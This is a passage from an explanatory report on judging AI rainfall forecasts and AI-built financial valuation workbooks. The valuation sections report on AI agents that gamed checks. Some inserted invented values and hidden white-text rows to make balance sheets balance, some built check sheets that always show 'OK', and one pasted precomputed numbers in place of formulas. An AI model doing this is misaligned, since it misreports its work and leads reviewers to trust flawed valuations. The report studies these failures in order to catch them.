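Work in Switzerland suggests that a more elaborate correction can remove much of the false rain. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026) compared AIFS with observations, counting a grid cell as wet if it received at least 0.1 mm in six hours. Cells where AIFS predicted rain and none fell were about 18 times as common as cells where it missed rain. On nearly dry occasions, rain fell on 1.1% of the area on average, but AIFS predicted it over 19%. A neural network that corrected the finished forecasts reduced the predicted rain area to 5%.

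Across all occasions, the two correction networks in the study removed about 65% of the false alarms and kept about 90% of the correctly forecast rain, but they recovered at most 15% of the rain that AIFS had missed. A correction can remove false rain fairly easily, but it has little information for restoring missed rain where the forecast shows none. Correction may still be the best option for a weather service that can't retrain the model.

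### Testing the atmosphere around the rain

A forecast's rainfall values can satisfy all these rules while the rest of its atmosphere becomes unrealistic. Two benchmarks from 2026 test for this by checking relationships between pressure, temperature, wind and humidity.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) applied nine measures to 10-day forecasts from five systems, with one forecast for each day of 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are AI weather models, NeuralGCM combines a neural network with a solver for physical equations, and the fifth system is the IFS. The reference was the ERA5 reanalysis.

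For rainfall, the most relevant measure is the total water vapour in the atmosphere. Evaporation adds to it and rain removes it, so the total should not rise or fall steadily without a reason. The team fitted a straight line to each forecast's total, expressed the slope as a percentage per day and subtracted ERA5's slope. The table shows this drift and two other results, each for the full ten days or for day 10.

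| System | Drift in water vapour, % per day | Effective resolution, km | Extra wind imbalance, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | −0.10 | 112 | 0.2 |
| NeuralGCM | +0.02 | 315 | −0.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 505 | 1.8 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 1,127 | 2.1 |
| FuXi | Not available | 3,128 | 28.8 |

By day 10, GraphCast has drifted to nearly 2% too much water vapour, and Pangu-Weather to almost 3% too little. The IFS, a physics-based model, also breaks this rule slightly, losing about 1%. Effective resolution is the size of weather pattern below which a forecast has lost more than half the wind energy in ERA5, so a large number means heavy smoothing. The last column compares the wind with the wind that the pressure pattern implies. By day 10, the mismatch between the two in FuXi was 28.8 m/s larger than in ERA5.

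Kasteleyn and colleagues did not test rainfall, because the public archive they used has no rainfall data for some of the models. They did not test AIFS either. Its developers expect errors in the total mass of air and water to stay small compared with other forecast errors over ten days, but they have not measured these mass errors systematically. The neural networks in the test date from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

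Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, looked inside extreme weather. They collected 820 events from 2022 to 2025 and set 6,317 forecasting tasks, which they fixed before looking at any model's output. Of these events, 275 were spells of heavy rain that lasted at least three days. The benchmark has 25 diagnostics, quantities such as the amount of moisture that the wind carries into an area. For each one, the team calculated the value in the forecast and in ERA5 and turned the difference into a score:

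score = 100 × exp(−(E/S)²)

E is the error and S is a fixed scale for that diagnostic. A forecast scores 100 if E is zero, 78 if E is half of S, and 37 if E equals S.

The scores for heavy rain were low. FengWu, the best of six AI models, averaged 34.8, GraphCast came second with 32.0, and the US physics-based model GFS scored 18.2. GraphCast was best at predicting the amount of water vapour, while FengWu was best at predicting how the wind moved and concentrated it. A forecaster could use such a result to decide which model to trust on a particular question, such as whether enough moisture will reach a valley to keep a storm going.

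The gap between the AI models and GFS is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, which the AI models also started from, whereas GFS started from its own analysis. When they scored GFS against its own analyses, its overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3, still below the lowest AI model's 35.5. The error measure may also favour smooth forecasts, as squared error does in training. The benchmark did not include the IFS or AIFS, and its rain diagnostics describe the air around the event, not how much rain fell.

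Physical tests can still find faults that ordinary scores miss. In forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather's and GraphCast's errors differed by no more than 10% for each of 15 wind, temperature, humidity and height fields, yet their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. ECMWF had a similar experience with AIFS, whose version 1.1 predicted vertical winds that were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected the circulation in which tropical air rises and then sinks farther from the equator, but Clare and colleagues report that these improvements did not lead directly to better forecast scores.

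### Faults that a passed check can hide

A forecast with no negative rain and no contradictions may still put the rain in the wrong place or predict far too little in a storm. A reviewer learns even less from a passed check when the software has forced the output to pass.

Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe how this went wrong in a model of their own. Their network simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. To make its water budget balance, they multiplied the rain everywhere by one factor:

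r = Q/P

P is the total rain that the network predicted for the globe, and Q is the total needed to balance evaporation and the change in water held by the air. If Q is 100 units and the network predicts 80, r is 1.25 and the corrected total is 100. If the network predicts 40, r is 2.5 and the corrected total is again 100. The training error was calculated from the corrected rain, so it was the same in both cases, and nothing in the training corrected the network's low totals.

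Over 18 passes through the training data, the network's global rainfall before correction went from 4% too low to almost 20% too low, and the necessary correction grew from about 2% to 24%. Meanwhile, the corrected rainfall came slightly closer to the target, and the water budget balanced at every step. Anyone who checked only the corrected output would have concluded that training was going well.

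Chapman and colleagues repaired the model by training it on the uncorrected rain and adding a penalty for the size of the correction. The correction fell below 1% within one more pass. In a smaller experiment, either change alone prevented the drift. They did not show that the finished forecasts had become worse. But a single factor for the whole globe can't repair errors that differ between regions, and they recommend tracking the size of the correction as well as the result of the check.

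The ReLU in AIFS also makes different negative values indistinguishable, since raw outputs of −0.2 and −5 mm both become zero. So far these negative values look sensible. When Moldovan and colleagues removed the ReLU from the trained network, the raw output was strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. They think the raw output stays realistic because the network calculates rain from the same internal state as humidity, and training does correct humidity at dry points.

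A forecaster who receives only the finished AIFS fields can't see these raw values. But ECMWF publishes the model, so a weather service can run it without the final layer and record how many points the ReLU would set to zero and how far below zero they are. If either number changed suddenly while the weather was much like last week's, that would be a reason to look at the maps, even if the finished forecast passed every check.

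## Judging a rainfall forecast that looks plausible

A forecast of 20 mm passes every check for impossible values, even if 40 mm falls. To judge it, a forecaster needs to know whether the model usually forecasts too much or too little rain. Many AI weather models forecast drizzle too often and heavy rain too rarely, and much of both errors comes from how developers train them.

### How training on squared error blurs the rain

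Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring grid cells, with even odds, and leave the other dry. Forecasting 20 mm in both cells always gives a mean squared error of 20², or 400. Forecasting 40 mm in one cell and nothing in the other gives zero if the model picks the right cell and 40², or 1,600, if it picks the wrong one, which averages 800. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, as in the earlier example of the two towns. But if the weather service issues a warning at 30 mm, only the forecast that puts all the rain in one cell can trigger one.

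The calculation works for any odds. If a cell has probability p of receiving A mm and otherwise stays dry, a forecast of f mm has an expected squared error of

p(A − f)² + (1 − p)f²

The expected squared error is smallest when f = pA, the average amount. If the 40 mm falls on one of ten cells, each equally likely, the best forecast is 4 mm in every cell. Nine cells then stay dry despite a forecast of rain, and the other gets ten times the forecast amount, so the same training rule produces both the extra drizzle and the missing heavy rain. Training on absolute error would not solve the problem, because the best forecast would then be the median, which is zero in every cell, and the forecast would show no rain at all.

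Blurring usually grows with lead time, because a storm's position is much less certain a week ahead than a day ahead. In *Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025), every model underestimated extreme rain. The AI models underestimated it more than the IFS did, and their extremes weakened as lead time increased.

Developers can avoid much of this by training a model to produce an ensemble. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which compares a whole range of forecast amounts with the observed one:

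CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of z mm of rain or less. H(z) is 0 when z is below the observed rainfall and 1 otherwise. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. Suppose half the members of an ensemble put the 40 mm in one cell and half put it in the other. In each cell, F is 0.5 between 0 and 40 mm, while H is either 0 or 1, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 40, or 10 mm, whichever cell gets the rain.

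| Forecast for the two cells | Mean squared error | Average CRPS, mm | Can it show 30 mm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in both | 400 | 20 | No |
| 40 mm in one, none in the other | 800 | 20 | Yes, but in the wrong cell half the time |
| Ensemble with half its members for each cell | 400 for the ensemble mean | 10 | Yes, with a 50% chance in each cell |

The ensemble has the best CRPS because the share of its members predicting each rainfall amount matches the probability of that amount. But a forecaster who looks only at the ensemble mean sees the same blurred 20 mm.

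Forecasters can make an ensemble with less computing by running a single-forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues did this with three AI models in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), using 50 members and four ways of altering the starting conditions. Their cases included the 2022 floods in Pakistan. The ensembles came closer to the skill of AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble but did not match it, and the models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. Varying the starting conditions can't fully remove the blurring, because every member still comes from a network that learned to forecast averages.

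### Coarse grids and biased training data

A coarse grid smooths out a storm's peak rainfall, even when the forecast puts the storm in exactly the right place. If 100 mm falls on an area 10 km by 10 km and the rest of a 30 km by 30 km grid cell stays dry, the cell average is only about 11 mm. A forecast of 11 mm is then correct as an average but far too low for people under the storm.

In *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, Lee, Yang and Kim (2025) scored six forecasting systems against radar over the Korean Peninsula in summer 2024. GraphCast, which has a grid of about 25 km, forecast 1 mm in six hours too often but scored best at 10 mm. It forecast 25 mm too rarely, as did the global physics-based models, while systems with grids of 2 or 3 km forecast it about as often as it fell. The coarse grid therefore explains part of why GraphCast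 forecast 25 mm too rarely. At 50 mm GraphCast was the worst of the six, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the error measures used in training.

Their own system was trained on radar data and calculates rain from the IFS's forecast of the atmosphere. During training, a second network learned to tell the system's rain maps from real ones, which penalized blurred maps. The system had the best scores at 25 and 50 mm. DeepMind had used the same kind of training for nowcasts, which are forecasts for the next hour or two. In 2021 Ravuri and colleagues asked more than 50 meteorologists to rank nowcasts from DeepMind's method and two others without knowing which was which, and the meteorologists put DeepMind's first in 89% of cases. This early test showed that forecasters value realistic detail. But a sharp storm in the wrong place can look as convincing on a map as one in the right place, so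 realism alone is a weak reason to trust a forecast.

The training data also add bias. Rain in the ERA5 reanalysis comes mostly from a physics-based model, so an AI model that copied ERA5 perfectly would copy its errors too. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that ERA5 shows rain in the tropics about twice as often as several satellite products do, and at the wrong time of day. ERA5 also underestimates rain from large clusters of tropical thunderstorms, which produce more than half of all tropical rain, by 25 to 34%.

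Too much drizzle and too little heavy rain can need separate fixes. The 2025 study of terrain-following coordinates tested versions of FuXi. A version with physical constraints but ordinary pressure levels, which cut through mountains, had little excess drizzle but underpredicted extreme rain the most. A version with levels that follow the ground but no constraints had the worst excess drizzle. The version with both kept drizzle low and produced more realistic extremes. A forecaster who hears that an update has reduced a model's excess drizzle should not assume that its heavy rain has improved too.

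### Measuring how often a model forecasts each amount

The frequency bias index, or FBI, shows whether a model forecasts an event too often or too rarely. It is the number of events forecast divided by the number observed:

FBI = (hits + false alarms)/(hits + misses)

Frequency bias is the number of times a model forecasts an event, such as more than 10 mm of rain in a day at a station, divided by the number of times the event occurs. A value above 1 means the model forecasts the event too often, and a value below 1 means too rarely. A forecast with a value of exactly 1 can still be useless, since a model could predict the right number of wet days and get every date wrong.

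Using the FBI, Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS predicted light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely. Below 1 mm, the early version's FBI was well above 1, while version 1.1.0's was close to that of the IFS, which was also above 1. Above 10 mm, both AIFS versions had an FBI below 1.

The team also used the Peirce skill score, which is the share of observed events that the model forecasts minus the share of non-events for which it raises a false alarm. AIFS clearly beat the IFS between 1 and 10 mm but scored lower above 10 mm. Yet Moldovan and colleagues think AIFS is more accurate when it does forecast heavy rain. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose heavy rain falls on 100 of 1,000 days.

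| Model | Days with heavy rain forecast | Hits | FBI | Share of its forecasts that are right | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 0.6 | 75% | 0.43 |
| B | 110 | 60 | 1.1 | 55% | 0.54 |

Model A's forecasts of heavy rain are right more often than Model B's, but A misses 55 of the 100 days of heavy rain, while B misses 40. A forecaster using a model like A should take its heavy-rain forecasts seriously but should not be reassured when it forecasts only moderate rain.

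AI models often forecast too little heavy rain, but not always. In *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events*, Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) studied atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air that cause much of the world's extreme rain. They compared AIFS and GraphCast with the US physics-based model GFS and the mean of its ensemble. In places with unusually heavy rain, the AI models forecast too much at short lead times, about the right amount on days 7 and 8, and too little by day 10. Part of the late shortage may come from forecasting rain in the wrong place, because a forecast with the right amount slightly to one side counts as too dry where the rain fell.

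The AI models were also better at predicting where rain would fall. The correlation between their forecasts and observed rain was above 0.70 one day ahead and still 0.27 to 0.29 on day 10. For the US models, it stayed below about 0.13 at every lead time. That is remarkably low for a one-day forecast from a major weather service, so another study needs to confirm the size of the gap.

### Tests over India, Africa and Australia

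Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI models during the South Asian monsoon, which brings India up to 80% of its yearly rain. Errors in the temperature and wind forecasts were 15 to 45% larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against the ERA5 reanalysis. Scores against a reanalysis can therefore make an AI model look more accurate than it is.

One study compared AIFS, GraphCast and GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, with India's rain gauges in the 2022 and 2024 monsoons. National totals agreed well, though the models were slightly too wet, perhaps because gauges lose some rain to wind and splashing. Within four regions, the models overestimated weak rain and underestimated moderate and strong rain. GraphCast had the smallest errors for the next day's rain in 2024, but it underestimated extreme rain in all four regions, and AIFS came closest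 to the gauges on those extremes. A service that chose its flood-warning model by average error would therefore have picked GraphCast, although AIFS was the better choice.

Schmitt and colleagues tested whether better training data would help. They retrained AIFS ENS on rainfall estimates from IMERG, a satellite product, and kept the network design, the CRPS and the ERA5 atmospheric data. They called the result Laxmi and ran 94 forecasts for 2024, each with 50 members. One day ahead, its CRPS for daily rain was 19% better than that of AIFS ENS and 20% better than that of the IFS ensemble. By day 10, its lead over AIFS ENS had shrunk to 3.4%. Laxmi also reduced the excess of drizzle (less than 3 mm a day) by a third.

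The heavy-rain results show how much the data matter. Laxmi forecast more than 50 mm in a day 68% as often as IMERG recorded it, while AIFS ENS and the IFS did so only about 30% as often. Training AIFS ENS on an ensemble score had not been enough to restore its heavy rain. Above 100 mm, the figures were 38% for Laxmi, 17% for the IFS and 4% for the single-forecast AIFS. Laxmi never forecast more than 300 mm, while the IFS forecast such amounts about 10% as often as they occurred.

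In ten tropical storms that struck India, Laxmi gave the best forecast of 150 mm in seven, the IFS in two and AIFS ENS in one. At 250 mm, Laxmi and the IFS were each best in five, so a forecaster facing a possible 250 mm still needs the IFS, which is the physics-based model. Laxmi had an advantage in these tests because Schmitt and colleagues scored every model against IMERG, the satellite product that Laxmi was trained on. Laxmi could score better by reproducing IMERG's errors. A comparison with independent rain gauges would show how much of the improvement is real.

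In their study of Africa, Nath and colleagues instead examined how much useful information a forecast holds after its bias is corrected. For each model, lead time and climate zone, they collected past forecasts of similar amounts and used the rain that followed to produce a new forecast, expressed as probabilities. The method assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of heavy rain. In the two-cell example, past forecasts of 20 mm would have been followed by 40 mm half the time and no rain half the time. The corrected forecast would therefore show the 50% chance of 40 mm that blurring had hidden.

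The study compared GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, a newer DeepMind ensemble, with the IFS, using three rainfall datasets that combine satellite and gauge data. In places that average at least 1 mm of rain a day, the AI models scored better than the IFS on all three datasets. Their lead was about 0.007 mm an hour against IMERG and half that against the other two, so its size depended heavily on the reference dataset. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the gain in the June-to-September season was more than 15% one day ahead and 2 to 5% at longer lead times. Above 2,000 m, there was little clear difference between the models. GraphCast, which issues a single forecast, did about as well as FGN overall after the correction, although FGN was better at long lead times. The score covers all amounts of rain, so these gains may not hold for floods.

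Correction can also weaken a good forecast of a rare storm. Esperson and Trotta (2026), in *Machine-learned forecasting and post-processing*, applied the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's correction system to AIFS and to the IFS's single forecast. Corrected AIFS had the better CRPS at every lead time from one to ten days. But when more than 200 mm fell in 24 hours on parts of the New South Wales coast in early July 2025, the correction drastically reduced the expected rain from both models, and the uncorrected maps were closer to what the satellite measured. The system had learned from only seven months of forecasts, which included very few days like that one. The expected amount also averages over the possible outcomes, which lowers the peak further. On a day with a rare storm, a forecaster should look at the uncorrected map and the probabilities as well as the corrected amount.

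### Record-breaking weather

The most cited evidence against AI models in extreme weather comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested records for heat, cold and wind. They left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases. They counted a record whenever a grid cell in 2018 or 2020 went beyond its 1979 to 2017 extreme for that calendar month. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce records in many neighbouring cells.

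The IFS's single forecast was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time, most clearly at short ones. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Choosing cases by what was observed can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. The IFS was still more accurate.

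All three AI models are from 2022 and 2023. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University told Tandon that they belong to an older generation, and Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University pointed out that extreme rain remains to be studied. Newer AI ensembles did much better on heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that 39 to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for FGN and 11 to 21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction brought the IFS down to 9 to 16%, so forecasters can remove much of this weakness without an AI model.

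Even the older models seem to hold more information about extremes than their raw forecasts show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the skill that the same three models and the IFS could reach after correction, and found that the AI models could reach higher skill in most cases. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that the models' forecasts often signalled a dangerous situation but gave too weak a value.

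The evidence for record rain and snow is mostly individual cases. AIFS indicated the Gulf Coast snowstorm of January 2025 ten days ahead, and both AIFS and the IFS forecast it accurately four days ahead. The storm brought New Orleans 8.0 inches of snow in a day, breaking the 1963 record of 2.7 inches, according to the University of Maryland. In the Queensland rainstorm around the start of February 2025, a gauge in the Cardwell Range measured nearly 1,700 mm in a week, and AIFS forecast very high totals near the range even five days ahead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GraphCast also forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and mention that it may have learned from similar storms elsewhere.

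The Queensland forecast may have been easier than the rainfall amounts suggest. When moist wind blows against a mountain range for days, the mountains largely determine where the rain falls. The location is then less uncertain, so a model trained to minimize squared error blurs the rain less. Scattered thunderstorms over flat land aren't tied to terrain in this way, so success in Queensland is a poor guide to how well the model forecasts summer storms.

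### The forecaster's comparison, step by step

Suppose AIFS Single forecasts 22 mm tomorrow for a town in a valley, and the local warning level is 30 mm. The number looks plausible, and a forecaster can test it with five comparisons.

A reviewer first compares the AI forecast with the physics-based and ensemble forecasts. If the IFS puts 45 mm in a narrow band over the next valley and AIFS Single spreads about 22 mm over both valleys, the two models may agree about the storm and differ only in how they represent uncertainty about its position. AIFS Single gives something close to the average of the possible outcomes, while a single IFS run gives one of them. The ensemble can show how large the uncertainty is. If 15 of 50 members exceed 30 mm in the town, the chance of that much rain there is about 30%, before any correction for the ensemble's bias.

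Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among several models adds less confidence than it seems to. A forecaster also shouldn't dismiss a model just because its forecast differs from the rest. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that before New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade, in February 2026, the GFS consistently predicted a major hit while AI models were less certain. Many forecasters held back, partly because the GFS had a poor reputation and no other model produced a similar forecast. One storm doesn't prove that the GFS is the better model, but it shows why a forecaster should check how the atmosphere in an outlying forecast differs from that in the others.

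The forecaster next compares the forecast with radar and gauge measurements. Some of the forecast period has usually passed by the time the forecaster reads it, so the first hours can be checked. If gauges upwind have collected 18 mm where AIFS forecast 6 mm, the storm is either stronger or earlier than forecast, and a sequence of radar images can show which. For rain several days away, this step can only test whether the forecast started from the right weather. The measurements are also imperfect, because gauges can catch too little rain in strong wind and satellite estimates are uncertain in heavy rain and over mountains.

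The forecaster then looks at the terrain. A 30 km cell may contain a ridge, a valley and a plain. AIFS receives summary figures for each cell's terrain, such as its average height and how much that height varies, but forecasts a single amount of rain for the whole cell. If tomorrow's wind will push moist air up the slope above the town, the town will probably get more than the cell's average. If the town lies behind the ridge, it will probably get less. The IFS and regional models have finer grids, so their forecasts deserve more weight here.

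Local records show how unusual a forecast amount would be. If the town's wettest day for this month brought 60 mm, 45 mm is rare but credible. A forecast of 200 mm would need a specific explanation, such as a storm that stalls over the valley. Records can be broken, though, as the snow in New Orleans showed. When several models approach or exceed the local record, a single AI forecast may well be too low.

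The last comparison is with the model's own past errors, preferably for the same place, season, lead time and model version. An FBI of 0.5 for 30 mm means that such rain occurs twice as often as the model forecasts it. Looking up earlier forecasts of 20 to 25 mm is better than doubling the 22 mm, because many days with that forecast turn out drier. If the gauge passed 30 mm after 12 of 40 such forecasts, the chance is again about 30%. If the weather service has already corrected the forecast statistically, the forecaster should not correct for the same bias again.

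Past errors also help in judging light rain. In *SwAIther-Precip*, the Swiss study of AIFS, the correction networks removed 78% of false rain that lay more than two grid cells from any real rain, but only 44% of false rain right beside real rain. Drizzle forecast far from any weather system is therefore a good candidate for deletion, while the edge of a real rain area is much harder to judge.

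## Checking an AI-built valuation for mechanical errors

A valuation workbook has to satisfy dozens of hard accounting checks, while only two of the rules for a rainfall forecast are hard checks at every point. The GAUGE benchmark by Lu and colleagues limits a workbook's overall score if it has any one of eight serious failures. Software can test for all eight, although some of the tests catch less than their names suggest.

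### Rules that connect the accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns, called its assets, and the claims on them. Lenders and suppliers hold claims called liabilities, and the rest belongs to the shareholders as equity, so assets always equal liabilities plus equity. Suppose a bakery has assets of $100,000, liabilities of $60,000 and equity of $40,000. If it borrows $20,000 to buy an oven, its assets rise to $120,000 and its liabilities to $80,000. A workbook that includes the oven but omits the loan shows assets of $120,000 against claims of $100,000. Lu and colleagues fail a workbook if the gap exceeds 0.1% of assets in any forecast year.

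The cash flow statement lists the cash that came in and went out during the year. Cash at the start plus these movements must equal the cash on the year-end balance sheet. If the bakery starts with 10, earns 15 from its customers, borrows 20 and spends 20 on the oven, it ends with 25. If the balance sheet shows 30, the cash flow statement doesn't explain 5 of it.

Large companies also report sales by segment, such as a region or a product line, and the segments must add up to the company's total after deducting sales between them. If the bakery's shops sell 70 and its wholesale arm sells 40, including 10 to those shops, sales to outside customers are 100, and the workbook has to show the 10 as a deduction. If the segments don't add up, the valuation is using a total that doesn't match the segment forecasts.

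### Rules for formulas, dates and sources

A forecast cell should hold a live formula, such as last year's sales times one plus the growth rate. If an agent instead pastes in a calculated result, 105, the cell looks the same but stays at 105 when a reviewer lowers the growth rate from 5% to 3%, so the reviewer can no longer test the assumptions. Lu and colleagues fail a workbook if more than 10% of its forecast cells are typed numbers. *MBABench* (2026), another spreadsheet benchmark, describes an agent that filled the output columns of a trading simulation, more than 1,000 rows long, with correct numbers it had calculated outside the spreadsheet. Comparing those numbers with the right answers would not have exposed the problem, but a language model that graded the formulas detected it.

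A valuation dated 30 April may use only information available by that date. In GAUGE, 17 of 1,011 completed workbooks failed a check of this rule, each because a formula calculated one year's figure from a later year's. The agents had little chance to make the more common mistake of using later news, because they had no internet access and their input files contained no later data.

An agent that searches the web can easily make that mistake. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a tool that a UK venture fund uses to screen start-ups. Tang and Carson tested it on the fund's past investments without limiting its searches to pages from before each decision. The tool found outside support for 64% of the factual categories at companies that later more than doubled in value, against 38% at companies the fund wrote off. Successful companies leave more traces online, so some of the tool's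 apparent skill may be hindsight. A reviewer has to check when each source was published, because a date check on spreadsheet cells can't detect this problem. Even checking the sources doesn't reveal what information the language model retained from its training.

Every important assumption also needs a source that a reviewer can open. Lu and colleagues test only whether a cited spreadsheet cell exists and is not empty. Their first version of the test also required every number in the investment memo to appear in the list of assumptions. They narrowed it after 77% of workbooks failed, mostly because memos contain many numbers that are not assumptions. A source that opens may still not support the claim. In a separate trial of the venture fund's tool on 20 applications, two reviewers found that sources fully supported 84% of 240 cited claims, but 70% of the reports needed at least one correction.

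### Circular references and the value of the shares

A circular reference is a formula that depends on its own result. The discount rate often creates one because it weights the cost of equity and the cost of debt by the value of each, and the value of the equity is the result of the valuation. The spreadsheet has to start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of guessing that a company's equity is worth 60 million dollars, getting 80 million from the valuation and stopping there. Suppose the company has 40 million of debt at 4%, its shareholders require a 10% return, and it generates 9.12 million a year for ever, ignoring tax. The guess of 60 million gives a discount rate of 7.6% and an equity value of 80 million.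 Using 80 million instead raises the rate to 8% and lowers the equity value to 74 million. Repeating the calculation until the value stops changing gives 75.2 million, so stopping after the first round gives an answer 6% too high. GAUGE's check catches a circular formula that shows an error or can't be calculated, but an unfinished calculation shows an ordinary number. Software will catch it only if it compares the weights in the discount rate with the final equity value.

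The last of the eight checks covers the step from enterprise value, which belongs to lenders and shareholders together, to the value of the shares. If a business is worth $160 million and has $50 million of debt and $10 million of cash, its shares are worth 160 − 50 + 10, or $120 million, which is $12 each if there are 10 million shares. An agent that adds the debt and subtracts the cash gets $200 million, or $20 a share, which is 67% too high but doesn't look strange. The workbook must also subtract other claims, such as preferred shares. Analysts usually skip this step for banks and value their equity directly.

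The value also has to be for the right date. One of the 101 tasks that Poeltl and colleagues set asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027. In that workbook, Excel's standard discounting function gives the value on 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 9%, the error understates the company's value by about 5%.

### How one failure can disqualify a workbook

The workbook that passed 96% of its tests was a valuation of the US telecoms company Verizon, built by the agent DeepSeek v4-flash. Its cash figures matched in every year, all 314 forecast cells that the software examined contained formulas, and the arithmetic from enterprise value to share price was correct. But assets differed from liabilities plus equity by 21 to 22% in all five forecast years. The gap was $83 billion in the first year and $96 billion in the last.

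The size of the gap doesn't show which entry is wrong. If the workbook has left out debt, the shares are worth far less than it calculates. If the error is in unpaid customer bills, the cash flows may be wrong. If it is in goodwill, the premium that Verizon paid for companies it bought, the valuation might be unaffected. Until someone finds the error, the share price is unusable, and the 24 passed tests don't help to locate it. Another warning was that the workbook valued the shares at $108.57, while the agent's memo gave a range of about $35 to $42.

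Lu and colleagues therefore give any workbook that doesn't balance a score of at most 40 out of 100. Without the cap, this one would have scored about 70. They also re-ranked the 24 agents using plain averages with no caps. The order changed for 11 of the 276 pairs of agents, and in 10 of those, the agent whose workbooks had serious failures more often ranked higher under the plain average.

The agent had built a sheet of checks that showed FAIL for the balance sheet in all five years, but it never recalculated the workbook to see the results. A reviewer could have rejected the valuation within a minute of opening the sheet of checks.

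A sheet on which every check passes is much weaker evidence. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose overall flag could show "OK" while one of the checks it summarized was broken. In one, the flag counted cells containing the word "FAIL" and ignored cells containing an error code. In another, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average.

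Agents can also force a check to pass. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had finance professionals grade workbooks from two agents, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The graders often found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had inserted implausible, invented values. One agent used about 88 hidden, unlabeled rows of white text to imitate a standard Excel function. These invented values have the same effect as the rainfall correction that made a model's water budget balance while its rainfall drifted. A reviewer should ask what makes the balance sheet balance. Cash or a credit line can legitimately absorb a difference, but a large entry named "other" that changes every year needs an explanation.

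Recalculating the workbook helps an agent find its errors but doesn't ensure that it fixes them. Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated every workbook it completed in GAUGE, and 40% still did not balance. In one, for General Motors, the model's own check showed the gap, but the model ran out of turns while still tracing an error in the interest expense.

The checks can also fail sound work. Lu and colleagues tried theirs on professional brokers' research models, and these failed too, partly because they contained broken links to data terminals and layouts the software could not read. Of the workbooks senior analysts completed for GAUGE, 17% failed at least one check, compared with 10% for the best agent, although the analysts' work was much better overall. A failed check doesn't prove that the value is wrong, but it is a reason to hold the valuation back until someone has found the cause.

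### Two results that cannot be right

A reviewer can catch some errors without knowing accounting. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, report that a chatbot gave a company a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. They also found averages outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

Suppose a company scores 0.4 on one measure and 0.6 on another, and a chatbot reports the weighted average as 0.71. With equal weights the average is 0.5. With weights of 60% and 40% it is 0.48 or 0.52, depending on which measure counts for more. A reviewer can reject 0.71 without knowing the weights, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it unless a weight is negative.

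The simplest way to avoid arithmetic errors is to have ordinary code do the calculations instead of the language model. In the venture fund's tool, the model rates each of six categories, and code multiplies the ratings by fixed weights and adds up the results. The ratings may still be poor, but the code calculates the total from them correctly.

The other impossible result comes from the terminal value formula. Suppose a company generates 10 million dollars this year, and a workbook assumes growth of 5% a year for ever with a discount rate of 4%. Next year's cash is 10.5 million, so the formula gives

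10.5/(0.04 − 0.05) = −1,050 million

When the growth rate is higher than the discount rate, as in the earlier example with 9.5% growth and a 9% discount rate, a profitable company appears to have a negative value.

Software should compare the growth rate with the discount rate directly, because checking for negative valuations can miss the error. If the company were losing 10 million a year, the same rates would give −10.5/−0.01, or plus 1,050 million, which might pass for the value of a promising start-up. The direct comparison would still accept a growth rate of 3.9%, which values the company that generates 10 million at 10.4 billion, more than 1,000 times its yearly cash. Rejecting that figure requires a judgment about how fast a company can grow for ever.

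### The Spanish regulator's test of four chatbots

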